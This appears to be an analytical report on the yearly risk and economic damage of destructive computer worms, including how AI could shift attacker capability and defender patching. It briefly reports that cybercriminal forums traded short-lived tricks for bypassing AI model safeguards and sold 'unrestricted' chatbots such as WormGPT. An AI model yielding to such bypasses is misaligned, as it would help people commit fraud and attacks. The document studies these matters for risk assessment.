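How a gang makes money also affects whether its worm destroys anything. The Russian group behind the Storm Worm used infected computers to attack websites for a fee. A gang that rents out computers wants them to keep working, but a ransomware gang earns money by making files unusable.

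Herley limits the argument about profit to crime committed for money (*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, 2016). Where very high security is needed, he accepts the traditional rule that defenders must protect against every attack. The profit argument therefore helps predict theft and extortion, but it helps predict destruction only when the attacker makes money from it. It gives no reason to expect restraint from a vandal, a terrorist or a state at war.

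### How criminal groups hold back

Even a profitable worm can attract too much attention. Halstead and Righetti know of no criminal group that has released a worm designed to infect and damage as many systems as possible, although some groups very likely had the skill to do so between 1998 and 2008.

The main example of a capable actor holding back is Conficker, which a Ukrainian group released in 2008. It infected about 10 million systems, far more than the group had intended, and security researchers around the world began watching it. The group controlled this network but never used it for a major attack, because it was "too hot to use".

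This is good evidence that criminals fear the police, but the group held back only after the worm was spreading. It could do so because Conficker waited for instructions. If the worm had been built to encrypt files as soon as it reached a computer, its makers could not have held back after releasing it, and the same misjudgement about how far it would spread could have caused a disaster.

Criminals also have to avoid angering the government that shelters them. Russia rarely prosecutes its cybercriminals, but it made an exception for the ransomware group DarkSide after its attack on Colonial Pipeline, a large American fuel pipeline, caused a diplomatic dispute with the United States. Another ransomware group, BlackMatter, said it would avoid certain sectors for this reason. What a gang says about its targets is weak evidence of how it behaves, but the incentive is believable. A worm increases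 the risk because the gang can't choose the victims, and some of them may be in the country that protects it.

These restraints could all fail if politics changed. A government already in open conflict with the victims' countries might stop caring what its criminals did to them.

### What criminals have done with AI so far

If criminals were eager to use AI for destructive attacks, they might discuss it on the forums where they trade tools and advice. Hughes and colleagues searched more than 100 million posts from such forums, selected 97,895 discussions from November 2022 to December 2025 that contained AI-related terms, and closely read about 3,200 of them.

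Most of the real use of AI was in fraud and low-paid schemes that already relied on automation. People used it to fill websites with text for advertising money, run social media bots and chat with the victims of romance scams. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability or make a malicious payload meaningfully better. Beginners got little from AI coding tools and usually did better with scripts written by others.

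For a while, people on the forums were excited about "dark AI", chatbots sold as having no safeguards. WormGPT was the best known. The apparent developers of one eventually admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". By late 2024, users were complaining that tricks for bypassing mainstream models' safeguards stopped working within days or a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards are a real obstacle for unskilled users.

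A later update added data up to July 2026. From January, many forum members began using Anthropic's Claude, but mainly for ordinary programming. Methods for evading safeguards grew more elaborate. Members often complained that they had finished a project with AI but couldn't make money from it.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) finds a similar pattern among fraudsters on Dread, a dark-web forum. The study divides fraud into six stages. Talk of AI is common in the early stages, where people build up their abilities, and has become so routine that it attracts no extra attention. Only 8 of the more than 1,000 AI events fall in the stages where criminals carry out the fraud and take the money. AI first came up in those stages 18 and 27 months after ChatGPT's release.

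Both studies are about people who want money, so they are mostly relevant to theft. Hughes and colleagues deliberately leave out states and serious organised crime, and acknowledge that people with a successful method may keep it to themselves. The findings are a good reason to doubt that AI has already transformed everyday cybercrime, but a much weaker reason to doubt that somebody would release a destructive worm. This is because a vandal has nothing to sell, and one person in 200,000 would be easy to miss in a sample of forum posts.

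### Terrorist groups

Terrorists share the TA3 class with criminal gangs, but the usual deterrents work less well on them. They don't need a profit, they may welcome publicity, and some would accept prison or death.

Halstead and Righetti know of no significant data-damaging worm made by a terrorist group. Some worms have unknown makers, but a terrorist group would probably have claimed credit for any it had made. They aren't sure, however, that any such group had the skill to make one during the years when worms were easier to write. If none did, the lack of attacks doesn't show whether terrorists would have attacked if they could. Terrorist groups are the part of TA3 for which AI could matter most and the historical record is least informative.

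### States

The strongest states could build a destructive worm but almost never release one. Halstead and Righetti give several reasons. A worm is hard to control, so it may hit the attacker's own companies or its allies. The victims may retaliate. An exploit good enough for a worm is also valuable for spying, which governments in practice tolerate from one another, unlike destruction. A state that wants to destroy something often has better ways to do it, such as missiles.

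War weakens some of these reasons. Russia released NotPetya during its conflict with Ukraine. Yet Halstead and Righetti report that Russia has not used a worm since. Their source is a study from 2022, the year of the full-scale invasion. They suggest that the damage to other countries may have made Russia more cautious, but acknowledge that it may have lacked a suitable exploit or preferred to keep one for spying.

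Scholars have argued for years about whether states will wage cyber war. As Johansmeyer recounts, Thomas Rid holds that it will not happen, largely because it doesn't fit the classical idea of war. Gartzke thinks a major cyberattack on the United States would make sense only for a power that felt ready to face the US military. Other scholars think cyber war could still come. These arguments mostly concern war between states, so they don't cover a worm released for money, as WannaCry apparently was.

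Max Smeets adds that cyberweapons quickly become less effective because defenders fix the flaws they depend on. Attackers could therefore have reason to hold back an exploit while it is secret, but less reason to wait once a fix is on its way, as with the exploits leaked in 2017.

Johansmeyer writes in *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* that fear of runaway weapons and self-inflicted harm has led to "considerable restraint". The claim is plausible, but he offers no evidence for it there. Restraint is hard to study because a government that decides against releasing a worm has no reason to announce it.

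Halstead and Righetti worry most about North Korea. Heavy sanctions leave it short of money and with less to lose from further punishment. It also has few computers connected to the internet, so a worm would do it little direct harm. But its ally China, which supplies aid and accounts for most of its trade, is much more exposed.

North Korea seems to refrain from releasing more worms because other crimes pay better. It stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank, more than 300 times what WannaCry collected, and later took up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange. Banks and exchanges suit targeted attacks because they are rich and easy to identify. The Bangladesh theft took place in 2016, the year before WannaCry, so North Korea did not turn to targeted theft only after its worm failed, as people sometimes suggest. It was already good at targeted theft when it released WannaCry,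 and having a better option didn't stop it from trying a worm. That option is still a reason to expect fewer worms if North Korea's aim is money, but it would offer little reassurance in a war.

### Turning a short history into yearly odds

Halstead and Righetti have at most one relevant attack for each of the classes TA3, TA4 and TA5, so they combine several rough calculations and settle on a figure.

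- **TA3, criminal and terrorist groups: 4% a year.** No group released a worm knowing that it would cause destruction on the scale of a country, although some probably could have. As a second approach, they take the rate for lone hackers and divide it by 10 to 100, because there are fewer groups than individuals. This gives about 2% to 17%.
- **TA4, states such as North Korea: 4% a year.** They assume that North Korea could have released a major worm at any time from 1998 to 2009. It released none in those 12 years, which they take to imply a risk of at most one in 12, or 8%. WannaCry pushes the estimate up, and North Korea's success with targeted theft pushes it down.
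- **TA5, the strongest states: 3% a year.** NotPetya is one attack in 26 years, or about 4% a year. They also try a calculation based on war. Forecasting sites put the yearly chance of war between two of these states at 0.4% to 4%. If such a war had a 20% to 50% chance of leading to a destructive worm, the yearly risk from this route would be about 0.1% to 2%.

The calculation for TA3 divides by 10 to 100, but the survey's own estimates of about a million hobbyists and at most 1,000 TA3 groups mean that lone hackers outnumber groups by at least a thousand to one. Dividing by a thousand would give a figure below 0.2%. That is probably too low, because it treats a terrorist organisation as no more dangerous than a lone hobbyist. But the result depends so heavily on the divisor that the method can establish little.

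The 8% limit for TA4 is also too strict. If North Korea had a 22% chance of releasing a worm each year, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that it released none in 12 years. A short period without attacks therefore rules out only very high willingness.

Halstead and Righetti say they have low confidence in all three estimates, but their 90% ranges are narrow, at 2% to 5% for TA3 and TA4 and 1% to 5% for TA5. With so few events to go on, I would expect ranges several times wider.

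### Why the estimates disagree

The table gives each group's median estimate of willingness over a year.

| Class | Authors | Experts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1: hobbyists | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| TA2: individual professionals | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| TA3: criminal and terrorist groups | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| TA4: states such as North Korea | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| TA5: the strongest states | 3% | 35% | 5% |

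Everyone agrees that some lone hacker would attack, but respondents disagree about organised groups and states, both between and within respondent groups. For every class, individual answers ranged from close to 0% to more than 60%.

Suppose there are 300 TA3 groups, a number within the survey's range. The paper's 4% estimate then implies that the average group has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of releasing a destructive worm in a given year. The experts' 60% implies about 1 in 330, and the forecasters' 90% about 1 in 130. The 4% estimate can be right only if fear of arrest restrains almost every gang and terrorists are uninterested or very few. Two or three reckless groups worldwide would be enough to make the forecasters right, so their figure seems less extreme than it first looks.

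If capable groups had been 60% or 90% likely to attack each year, the 11 years without an attack from 1998 to 2008 would have been almost impossible. For those figures to be right now, something must have changed since. Ransomware is the best candidate, because cryptocurrency has made ransoms far easier to collect and encrypting files is now an ordinary criminal business. The respondents may also have imagined a smaller attack than the one intended. A worm that encrypts the files of a few dozen companies would appeal to many more gangs than the intended one, which does damage across a whole country.

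For TA4, the authors' 4% implies that WannaCry was close to a one-off. If these states were always capable, the forecasters' 18% would mean an attack about every five years, and the experts' 57% would mean an attack in most years. On the experts' figure, the lack of attacks since 2017 would have to come from a lack of capability. Their estimate of capability is low, which brings the yearly chance of an attack down to 8.5% and gives about a 49% chance of no attack from 2018 to 2025. The forecasters think these states are more capable but less willing, and their figures give about a 36% chance of no attack over the same period, so we can't tell from recent history which group is right.

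The experts' 35% willingness estimate for TA5 is the hardest to defend, because everyone agrees that these states are capable. At that level of willingness, they would have released about nine destructive worms in 26 years, but only one is on record. The experts could still be right if they expect much more open conflict between major powers than in the past.

These disagreements matter more as AI improves, because willingness limits how far a class's risk can rise. If AI made every TA4 state certainly capable, the yearly chance of an attack from that class would rise from 1.3% to 4% on the authors' figures, from 12% to 18% on the forecasters', and from 8.5% to 57% on the experts'. For TA3, it would rise from under 0.1% to 4% on the authors' figures and to 60% on the experts'. So two people who agree exactly about what an AI model can do, and roughly about the risk today, could still differ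 by a factor of 15 about the danger of releasing it.

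## How large are the losses, and how well are they known?

The model uses one damages figure for all five classes, so any error in it directly affects the result. The figure depends mostly on two worms from 2017, some extrapolation from them, and one insurance scenario.

### Direct losses, indirect losses and transfers

A worm causes direct losses to the firms whose computers it infects and indirect losses to others, such as a supplier whose orders stop or a factory that runs out of parts. Both kinds include interrupted business, reduced consumption, clean-up, legal payouts and insurance costs.

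Adding up each victim's losses can overstate the loss to society. Suppose a burglary closes a bicycle shop for a week, and the owner loses $5,000 in sales. Some customers buy from the shop across the road, which gains those sales, and others wait until the following week. The owner's loss is real, but society loses much less than $5,000.

Cyberattacks can also delay sales. After NotPetya, the German company Beiersdorf said that €35 million of its sales had slipped from the second quarter of 2017 to the third. An estimate that counts delayed revenue as lost would include the full €35 million.

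On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion in digital currency from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (2026). Binance promised to reimburse its customers in full. The amount stolen was more than half of NotPetya's estimated cost, but the theft mostly moved wealth from one owner to another, whereas NotPetya stopped people from working. Such theft can still cause wider harm, because US agencies say that North Korea uses stolen digital assets to pay for weapons, as Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*.

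### A poor record

The loss figures for early worms are too unreliable to be of much use. At a US congressional hearing in November 2003, estimates of the damage from the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Johansmeyer's dataset, which Halstead and Righetti use for the history of worms, gives $65 billion for SoBig and $67 billion for the MyDoom worm. Where sources disagree, Johansmeyer takes the higher figure, partly to show that even generous estimates of cyber losses are lower than many people claim. This is a fair way to make his argument, but it means that his figures aren't best guesses.

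None of the estimates comes with a calculation anyone could check. Because the dataset excludes attacks that hit only one company, it also omits some large losses, such as the $1.4 billion breach of the credit agency Equifax, which Johansmeyer mentions on The Loop, a political science blog.

Early estimates can also be much too low. Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $53 Billion* (2017), published a month after NotPetya, reports that the risk-modelling firm Cyence estimated NotPetya's cost at $850 million. Later estimates are three to twenty times as high.

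### What NotPetya cost

Halstead and Righetti found only one academic study that estimates NotPetya's cost and explains its method. In that study, *Pirates without borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023) started with eight firms outside Ukraine that the worm hit directly. Together, these firms reported $1.8 billion in losses, including lost or delayed revenue and repairs.

They then identified the firms' suppliers and customers and compared their finances with those of similar companies that had no link to a victim. The gap between the two groups is an estimate of the indirect loss, which came to $7.3 billion among the customers, about four times the direct loss. Adding the direct loss brings the total to $9.1 billion, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more.

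Comparing similar companies is better than adding up anecdotes because it removes changes that would have happened anyway. But it can't show whether a rival outside the sample gained the lost business, or whether sales recovered later. It is also unclear whether the $7.3 billion measures revenue or profit, since Halstead and Righetti describe it as a fall in revenue while the study's abstract refers to profits. Lost profit can be smaller than lost revenue, because a manufacturer that loses a $100 sale may also save $60 on materials and so lose only $40.

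The study's estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies, although about 75% of infections were in Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti adjust for this, allowing for Ukraine's lower incomes, and get roughly $17 billion.

Their second method starts from Ukraine instead:

1. Ukraine's finance minister said that NotPetya cost 0.5% of the country's GDP, or about $560 million.
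2. Ukraine had about 500,000 infections, which gives about $1,100 per infected computer.
3. For every other country, they scale this cost by income. German GDP per person was 17 times Ukraine's, so they assume that an infection in Germany cost 17 times as much.
4. Multiplying by the estimated number of infections in each country and adding up gives about $2.6 billion.

This method avoids counting sales that one firm lost to another, at least if the minister's figure truly measured national output. But nobody can verify that figure, and in the same article the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such numbers "rather arbitrary calculations". Income is also a crude guide to what an infection costs. NotPetya's foreign victims included large multinationals such as Maersk, where one infected network could delay cargo around the world.

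The two methods differ most on Ukraine's own losses. Raising the study's total to $17 billion implies that Ukraine lost more than $4 billion, several times the minister's figure. Halstead and Righetti give more weight to the academic study and estimate total damages at around $10 billion. That seems a reasonable central figure, but anything from $3 billion to $17 billion would fit the evidence.

### What WannaCry cost

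No comparable study exists for WannaCry, so Halstead and Righetti derive an upper limit on its cost from NotPetya, which they estimate cost about $17,000 per infection. WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers, so at that rate it would have cost about $4 billion. The true figure was probably lower, because NotPetya wiped whole disks, while WannaCry encrypted mainly data files, which victims could sometimes recover.

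For a lower figure, Halstead and Righetti use the English National Health Service (NHS), one of WannaCry's best-known victims. A 2019 study by Ghafur and colleagues put the cost to hospitals and specialist clinics at about £6 million. Scaling this up to the whole NHS and then to the world gives around $1 billion. Halstead and Righetti have little confidence in their result because it requires several subjective assumptions.

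The estimate of the NHS's losses is uncertain too. England's health department put them at £92 million, about 15 times as much. If the world economy had lost the same share of its output as the NHS lost of its budget, global losses would have been $4.4 billion using the lower estimate and $68 billion using the higher one. Both totals are probably far too high, because the worm hit the NHS unusually hard. But since estimates for one public health service with published accounts differ by more than a factor of ten, the range of $1 billion to $4 billion for the whole world looks too narrow.

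### How much worse could the 2017 worms have been?

WannaCry had a kill switch, and the creators of NotPetya aimed it at one country. Microsoft had released a patch about two months before WannaCry and just over three months before NotPetya. Without these limits, the losses could have been far higher. Halstead and Righetti try three ways of estimating how high, but have little confidence in any of them.

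#### Letting WannaCry run

Before the kill switch took effect, WannaCry's infections were doubling about every 1.2 hours. The first method extrapolates this growth, assuming that no computer had the patch. It starts from damage of $2 billion, or about $8,700 per infected computer, and assumes each new infection costs the same.

| Extra hours of spread | Infected computers | Damage |
|---|---|---|
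| 0 (actual) | 230,000 | $2 billion |
| 4 | 2 million | $21 billion |
| 8 | 24 million | $210 billion |
| 13 | 444 million | $3.9 trillion |

A worm's growth slows as it runs out of new computers to infect, so the number of infections follows an S-curve. This slowdown matters only near the end. With 400 million vulnerable computers, an S-curve with the same early growth gives about 22 million infections after eight extra hours, barely fewer than in the table, and about 205 million after thirteen.

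The defenders' response matters earlier, because they start disconnecting machines and installing patches within hours. An attacker could avoid much of this response by delaying the payload until the worm had spread, though that would make the worm harder to write. Halstead and Righetti think the defenders' response makes losses above $200 billion less plausible.

The assumption of a constant cost per computer is probably the weakest part. A company may have to shut down once 10% of its computers are infected, so infecting the other 90% would add much less to the loss. Clean-up also gets cheaper per machine, because a method that works on a million computers also works on the next million. For these reasons, Halstead and Righetti consider losses above $100 billion less plausible.

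Both of their points lower the estimate, but a larger attack could also raise the cost per company. Crosignani and colleagues found that customers suffered more when they had few other suppliers. When a worm stops one shipping line, its customers can move their cargo to another, which gains the business. If the worm stopped every large shipping line at once, customers would have nowhere to move their cargo, and no competitor would gain the lost business.

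#### Applying Ukraine's losses to the world

The second method starts from the minister's claim that NotPetya cost Ukraine 0.5% of its GDP. Applying that percentage to the world's GDP of $81.7 trillion gives $408 billion.

This relies on the unverified claim and also assumes that a worm could reach the whole world as thoroughly as NotPetya reached Ukraine. NotPetya got in through Ukraine's dominant accounting program, and no such program dominates the world market. A global version would need another way in, such as attacking vulnerable computers directly over the internet, as WannaCry did.

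#### Replacing destroyed computers

A Ukrainian official said that about 10% of the country's computers failed on the day of the attack and that half of those were beyond repair. If a worm destroyed the same 5% of the world's 2 billion computers, owners would have to replace 100 million machines. At $500 each, this would cost $50 billion. (Halstead and Righetti give the answer as $25 billion, which doesn't match their own inputs.)

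This method leaves out all lost business, so its estimate of total damage is too low. On the other hand, wiping a disk doesn't normally destroy the hardware, and many owners could reinstall the software for less than the price of a new computer.

### The Lloyd's scenarios

The most detailed worst case comes from the insurance industry. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Bashe attack* (2019), produced for a group that includes Lloyd's, models an imaginary worm. The attack starts with an infected email that forwards itself to all of the victim's contacts, and within 24 hours it encrypts the data on 30 million devices (Lloyd's, *Global ransomware attack could cost businesses almost $200bn, new study finds*).

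There are three versions. The last two figures for encrypted computers are Halstead and Righetti's inferences.

| | S1 | S2 | X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices running the targeted software | 43% | 97% | 97% |
| Infected companies | 250,000 | 501,000 | 613,000 |
| Encrypted computers | 30 million | About 60 million | About 73 million |
| Direct loss | $59 billion | $110 billion | $133 billion |
| Indirect loss | $26 billion | $49 billion | $60 billion |
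| Total | $85 billion | $159 billion | $193 billion |

In X1, the worm also deletes backups. The modellers estimated the number of infected computers by scoring each industry on how often ransomware had hit it and how well it could defend itself, then combining these scores with data on company sizes worldwide. Most of the direct loss comes from lost productivity and consumption. In S1, clean-up costs $8 billion, at $350 per device, while ransoms come to only about $1 billion because victims recover 4% of devices by paying.

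The total is about $2,600 to $2,800 per infected computer, roughly a third of the cost used in the WannaCry extrapolation. At $2,700 each, the 24 million infections after eight extra hours would cost about $65 billion instead of $210 billion. The modellers also assume that a worm infects about 15% of the computers in a typical affected company. That share may be too low for a worm that spreads without any action by the victim. NotPetya infected 90% of the computers at one Ukrainian bank, and WannaCry infected 90% of the systems at the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica.

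Indirect losses in the scenarios are a little under half of direct losses, whereas in the NotPetya study they were four times direct losses. If the NotPetya ratio applied to S1, the total would be about $295 billion instead of $85 billion. Two differences suggest a lower ratio: a worm that infects 250,000 companies turns many would-be indirect victims into direct ones, and NotPetya's victims included companies on which many others depended. But the scenario report doesn't explain in detail how indirect losses were calculated, so it is hard to tell whether the estimate is too low.

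Halstead and Righetti conclude that worst-case versions of the 2017 worms would have cost around $100 billion. They think similar damage would be harder to cause today. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 machine that WannaCry had infected, and modern security software can detect a worm by its behaviour even if the flaw it exploits is new.

Their range for a worm released now is $10 billion to $150 billion. The upper end roughly matches S2, even though they consider S1 the closest match to WannaCry. The lower end is harder to justify, because it would exclude a repeat of WannaCry, one of only two recent examples.

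### Why a few events dominate the average

Most cyber losses are small. In the database behind *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), 85% of events cost less than $2 million. About 5% cost more than $10 million, 1.4% more than $100 million and 0.17% more than $1 billion. The mean loss is higher than 90% of recorded losses.

Losses above $100 million are about 3.6 times rarer than losses above $10 million, and losses above $1 billion are about eight times rarer again. But size grows tenfold at each step, more than enough to offset the drop in frequency, so each step adds more to the average loss than the one below it. Statisticians call this kind of distribution heavy-tailed.

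*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) finds that cyber losses mostly follow distributions with an infinite mean. Actual losses are limited by the size of the world economy, but the finding means that the average of past losses doesn't stabilise as records get longer, because sooner or later a new event is large enough to change it.

The average annual loss from worms depends heavily on rare, very large attacks. WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion, about $10 billion of it from NotPetya. That is an average of about $650 million a year from 2009 to 2025. A single $100 billion worm in the same period would have raised the average to about $6.5 billion a year. If such a worm came once every 50 years on average, there would be about a 70% chance of seeing none in 17 years. Its absence from the record is therefore weak evidence that the average loss is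 low.

Heavy tails also affect the choice between a median and a mean. The expected loss is a mean, but Halstead and Righetti's main charts mark the medians of their simulations. Suppose that each of their two damage ranges is the central 90% of a lognormal distribution:

| Range for one worm | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion to $150 billion | $39 billion | $54 billion |
| $1 billion to $150 billion | $12 billion | $39 billion |

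Lowering the bottom of the range cuts the median by more than two-thirds but the mean by only about a quarter, because the mean depends mostly on the top of the range. To estimate the average yearly loss, it is more useful to know whether a $150 billion worm is possible than whether a small one would cost $1 billion or $10 billion.

### Recent large losses

The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover has one of the better-documented loss estimates. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that assesses major incidents, put the cost to the UK at £1.9 billion (about $2.55 billion), with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations (Wells, 2025). The attack on this one company cost about as much as WannaCry did worldwide.

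Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* reports that the analysts used six measures of the loss, including business interruption, incident response, rebuilding computer systems and supply chain disruption. Production stopped for five weeks. City AM's *£1.9bn price tag makes JLR Britain’s most expensive cyber attack* reports that more than half of the cost fell on the carmaker, so indirect losses were smaller than direct ones. This split is closer to the Lloyd's scenarios than to the NotPetya study.

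An estimate like this is much easier to check than the old worm figures because it lists the kinds of loss. But its narrow range probably reflects only uncertainty about the inputs, and is unlikely to cover larger doubts about the method, such as how many buyers waited for their cars or bought another make.

Accidents provide evidence too, because a failed update can stop as many computers as an attack. One such accident was the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, and another came on 12–14 November 2026, when Microsoft's email and office services failed around the world. *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) reports the range of estimates for the insured losses. The risk-modelling firm CyberCube thought the losses would most likely be below $100 million (Actuarial Post, *Less than $100m estimated losses from Microsoft outage*).

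In the Lloyd's scenarios, insurers would pay about an eighth of the damage, or $10 billion to $27 billion out of a total of $85 billion to $193 billion (Carrier Management, 2019).

Estimates of the wider cost depend on how far activity recovers afterwards. The consultancy Anderson Economic Group calculated that the technology failures of November 2026, including the Microsoft outage, cost the United States more than $6 billion, making that month the second-costliest of the century so far (CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026)). But in Southern Illinois University's *SIU experts* (2026), the economist Kevin Sylwester doubts that the Microsoft outage will show up in economic data six months later if activity rebounds. Both could be right, because $6 billion is only about 0.2% of what the US economy produces in a month, and people can make up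 some of the work they missed.

### The yearly cost of all cybercrime

Worms cause only a small part of the harm from hacking. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, another GovAI report, reviews 27 estimates of the total, which range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. Some of the highest estimates come from security companies, which may benefit from large numbers.

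The report builds its own estimate from three sources. A US survey of individuals, scaled up to the world, gives about $200 billion a year in direct losses. A British government survey of businesses gives about another $200 billion in losses and the cost of responding to attacks. Spending on security adds about $100 billion. The total is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

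Asking victims directly avoids relying on police reports. But both surveys come from rich countries, and scaling their results by GDP assumes that people elsewhere lose the same share of their income. The total also includes stolen money, so not all of it is a loss to society, unlike the damage from a wiped hard disk.

A 20% rise would add about $100 billion a year, the amount that some AI companies treat as a reason for extra safeguards. The extra losses could reach this level without any remarkable attack if AI made existing scams and break-ins somewhat more efficient, because they would add up across millions of small crimes. The $1 billion to $10 billion a year that Elite Exploit Uplift might add through worms equals a rise of only 0.2% to 2% in ordinary cybercrime. The definitions of damage differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a company worried about total harm shouldn't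 look only at worms.

Yet a 20% rise might go unnoticed. The uncertainty about the current total is many times larger than the rise, and the available indicators for 2026 point in different directions. In the figures that Stevenson (2026), in *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge*, collected:

- Criminals named 7,561 organisations on ransomware leak sites in the first nine months, around 40% more than a year earlier. These are mostly victims that refused to pay.
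- The average organisation faced 32% more attempted attacks a week in October than a year earlier, but many of these were automated scans.
- US agencies published 16% fewer reports of data breaches in the first half of the year. Only 21 states publish the reports they receive.

One incident can also distort a whole data series. One US count listed 343 million people's records as exposed in the first half of 2026, but 275 million of those came from a single attack on the education platform Canvas. The attackers supplied the 275 million figure, and public filings confirm only about 18,400 people.

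Even with a perfect measure of the total cost of cybercrime, an analyst would have to estimate what the cost would have been without AI to work out how much AI had added. Defence spending complicates this because it counts towards the total. If companies bought more security because they feared AI, the measured cost would rise even if criminals stole nothing extra.

### The harms that dollars leave out

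Halstead and Righetti count only economic losses, so if a worm started a war, their model would include only the economic damage done by the worm itself. The yearly cybercrime estimate excludes stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations because both are hard to measure.

Other harms are physical. In October 2026, an attack on the refrigeration systems of French supermarkets hit 150 to 200 Intermarché shops and almost 100 Coopérative U shops. Prosecutors indicated that it had led to fires, according to Digital Journal's *French supermarket chains say cyberattack forced refrigerator shutdown* (2026). The companies' losses would include the spoiled food but not the danger to people inside the shops.

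Losing a public service can also do more harm than the financial cost suggests. Stevenson reports that in November 2026, Britain's welfare department took its online benefits and pensions services offline after a serious cyber incident, disrupting access for millions of people. Someone who can't claim a benefit may struggle to buy food, even though the delay hardly changes national output.

Measuring losses in dollars also understates the harm to poor victims, who suffer more from losing $100 than rich people do. Ukraine's GDP per person in 2017 was 10 to 20 times smaller than in other countries that NotPetya hit. On the common assumption that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, a dollar lost in Ukraine did as much harm as $10 to $20 lost in those countries. The finance minister's $560 million would be equivalent to between $5.6 billion and $11 billion there.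 A worm that hit mainly poor countries could therefore do more harm than one that cost rich countries several times as much, but its damage in the model would be smaller.

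## How do patching and limits on access change the estimate?

When an AI tool that can find software vulnerabilities is released to the public, software vendors can use it too. They can find the flaws in their own products and send customers a patch. Until a customer installs the patch, their system is as vulnerable as before, and attackers who learn of the patch now know where the flaw is.

The worm model's formula for marginal risk leaves out what defenders gain from the same AI. Halstead and Righetti discuss defence separately, so their estimate of $1 billion to $10 billion a year covers only the attackers' gain.

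### Where defence enters the calculation

Defence can lower all three factors. If software makers find and fix flaws before attackers do, fewer attackers can develop an elite exploit, so capability falls. If fixes reach users sooner, an exploit is useful for less time, so a criminal has less reason to build a worm around it. However, someone who already has the exploit has more reason to hurry. Fixes also reduce damage by leaving a worm fewer computers to infect. Better detection and backups reduce damage too.

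In the earlier illustration, AI made individual professional hackers (TA2) much better at writing both exploits and worms, which raised the yearly chance of an attack from 4.2% to 20.5%. To keep the expected loss the same, defenders would have to cut the damage from a worm by about 80%, from $10 billion to $2 billion.

Lowering capability could be more effective, because a fix removes the flaw for every class of attacker, including the states that account for nearly all of the baseline risk. Suppose AI raises TA2's exploit capability to 25% and leaves its other skills unchanged, while AI-assisted fixing halves the exploit capability of every other class. TA2 is then 250 times as likely to attack, but the overall chance falls from 4.2% to about 3.8%. The halving is an invented figure, but the example shows that marginal risk can be negative.

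This is why knowing whether AI "favours attackers" isn't enough to tell how much risk it adds. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), define the balance as the defender's spending divided by the least an attacker must spend to reach a given level of success. A technology favours attackers if it raises this ratio. But Halstead and Righetti point out that attacks may become cheaper mainly for people who don't want to launch them.

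*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine common arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. For example, attackers need only one success and can choose when to strike, while defenders control the network and can monitor it. Lohn concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer. The question is easier to answer for worms, because it depends mostly on who finds flaws, who writes exploits and fixes, and how soon users install the fixes.

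### Finding flaws

Attackers and software makers can both use AI to look for flaws, and it is unclear which side gains more. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws, each side has the same chance of finding any given flaw, and the maker fixes whatever it finds at once. The attacker can use only the flaws it finds and the maker misses. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average. If each finds 50%, the attacker has 2.5. At 90% the average falls back to 0.9, and at 99% to about 0.1.

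Better searching for vulnerabilities can therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe reach the same conclusion from a more general model in which both sides invest more. Nobody knows how close today's software is to the point where the benefit shifts to defenders.

The example assumes that attackers and defenders search for flaws independently. If they use similar AI models, they may tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders. Halstead and Righetti note that attackers could reduce this overlap by using different models or instructions.

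It also matters whether the flaws run out. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, describe the rate of discovery after searching for a time t as:

R = C × t^(−α)

C is the initial rate, and α measures how quickly new flaws become harder to find. A search soon finds nearly everything it can if α is above 1, but keeps finding flaws for years if α is below 1. Simple automated testing, which feeds a program altered inputs until something breaks, had an α of 2 to 4. People who report flaws to companies for rewards had an α of about 0.4, so doubling their search time yields roughly 50% more flaws.

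Lohn and Jackson conclude that an AI that is faster but no more creative could help a company remove the easy flaws before it releases a product. They expect that a more creative AI would find more flaws in total, but would keep finding them in software that people already use, where each one has to be fixed on every user's machine.

### The race after a flaw becomes public

Once a flaw is public, attackers try to write an exploit before users install a fix, so AI that helps write exploits favours attackers. In an Anthropic test that Halstead and Righetti cite, Claude Mythos Preview wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the fix appearing.

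AI's help with writing fixes favours defenders, but they have less time to save on writing fixes than on installing them. In the data that Lohn and Jackson use, 78% of fixes exist before the flaw becomes public. Their fitted curve implies that the rest take about a month on average. Half of users take more than 100 days to install a fix.

The model calculates the exploitable share of computers by multiplying the share without the fix by the share of flaws for which an exploit exists. For flaws that become public before a fix is ready, the exploitable share peaks at 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year.

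The next table applies their curves to the more common case, in which a fix is ready from the start. It gives the average number of days a computer remains unpatched while an exploit exists.

| Speed of installation | Exploits written at past speeds | Every exploit written instantly |
|---|---|---|
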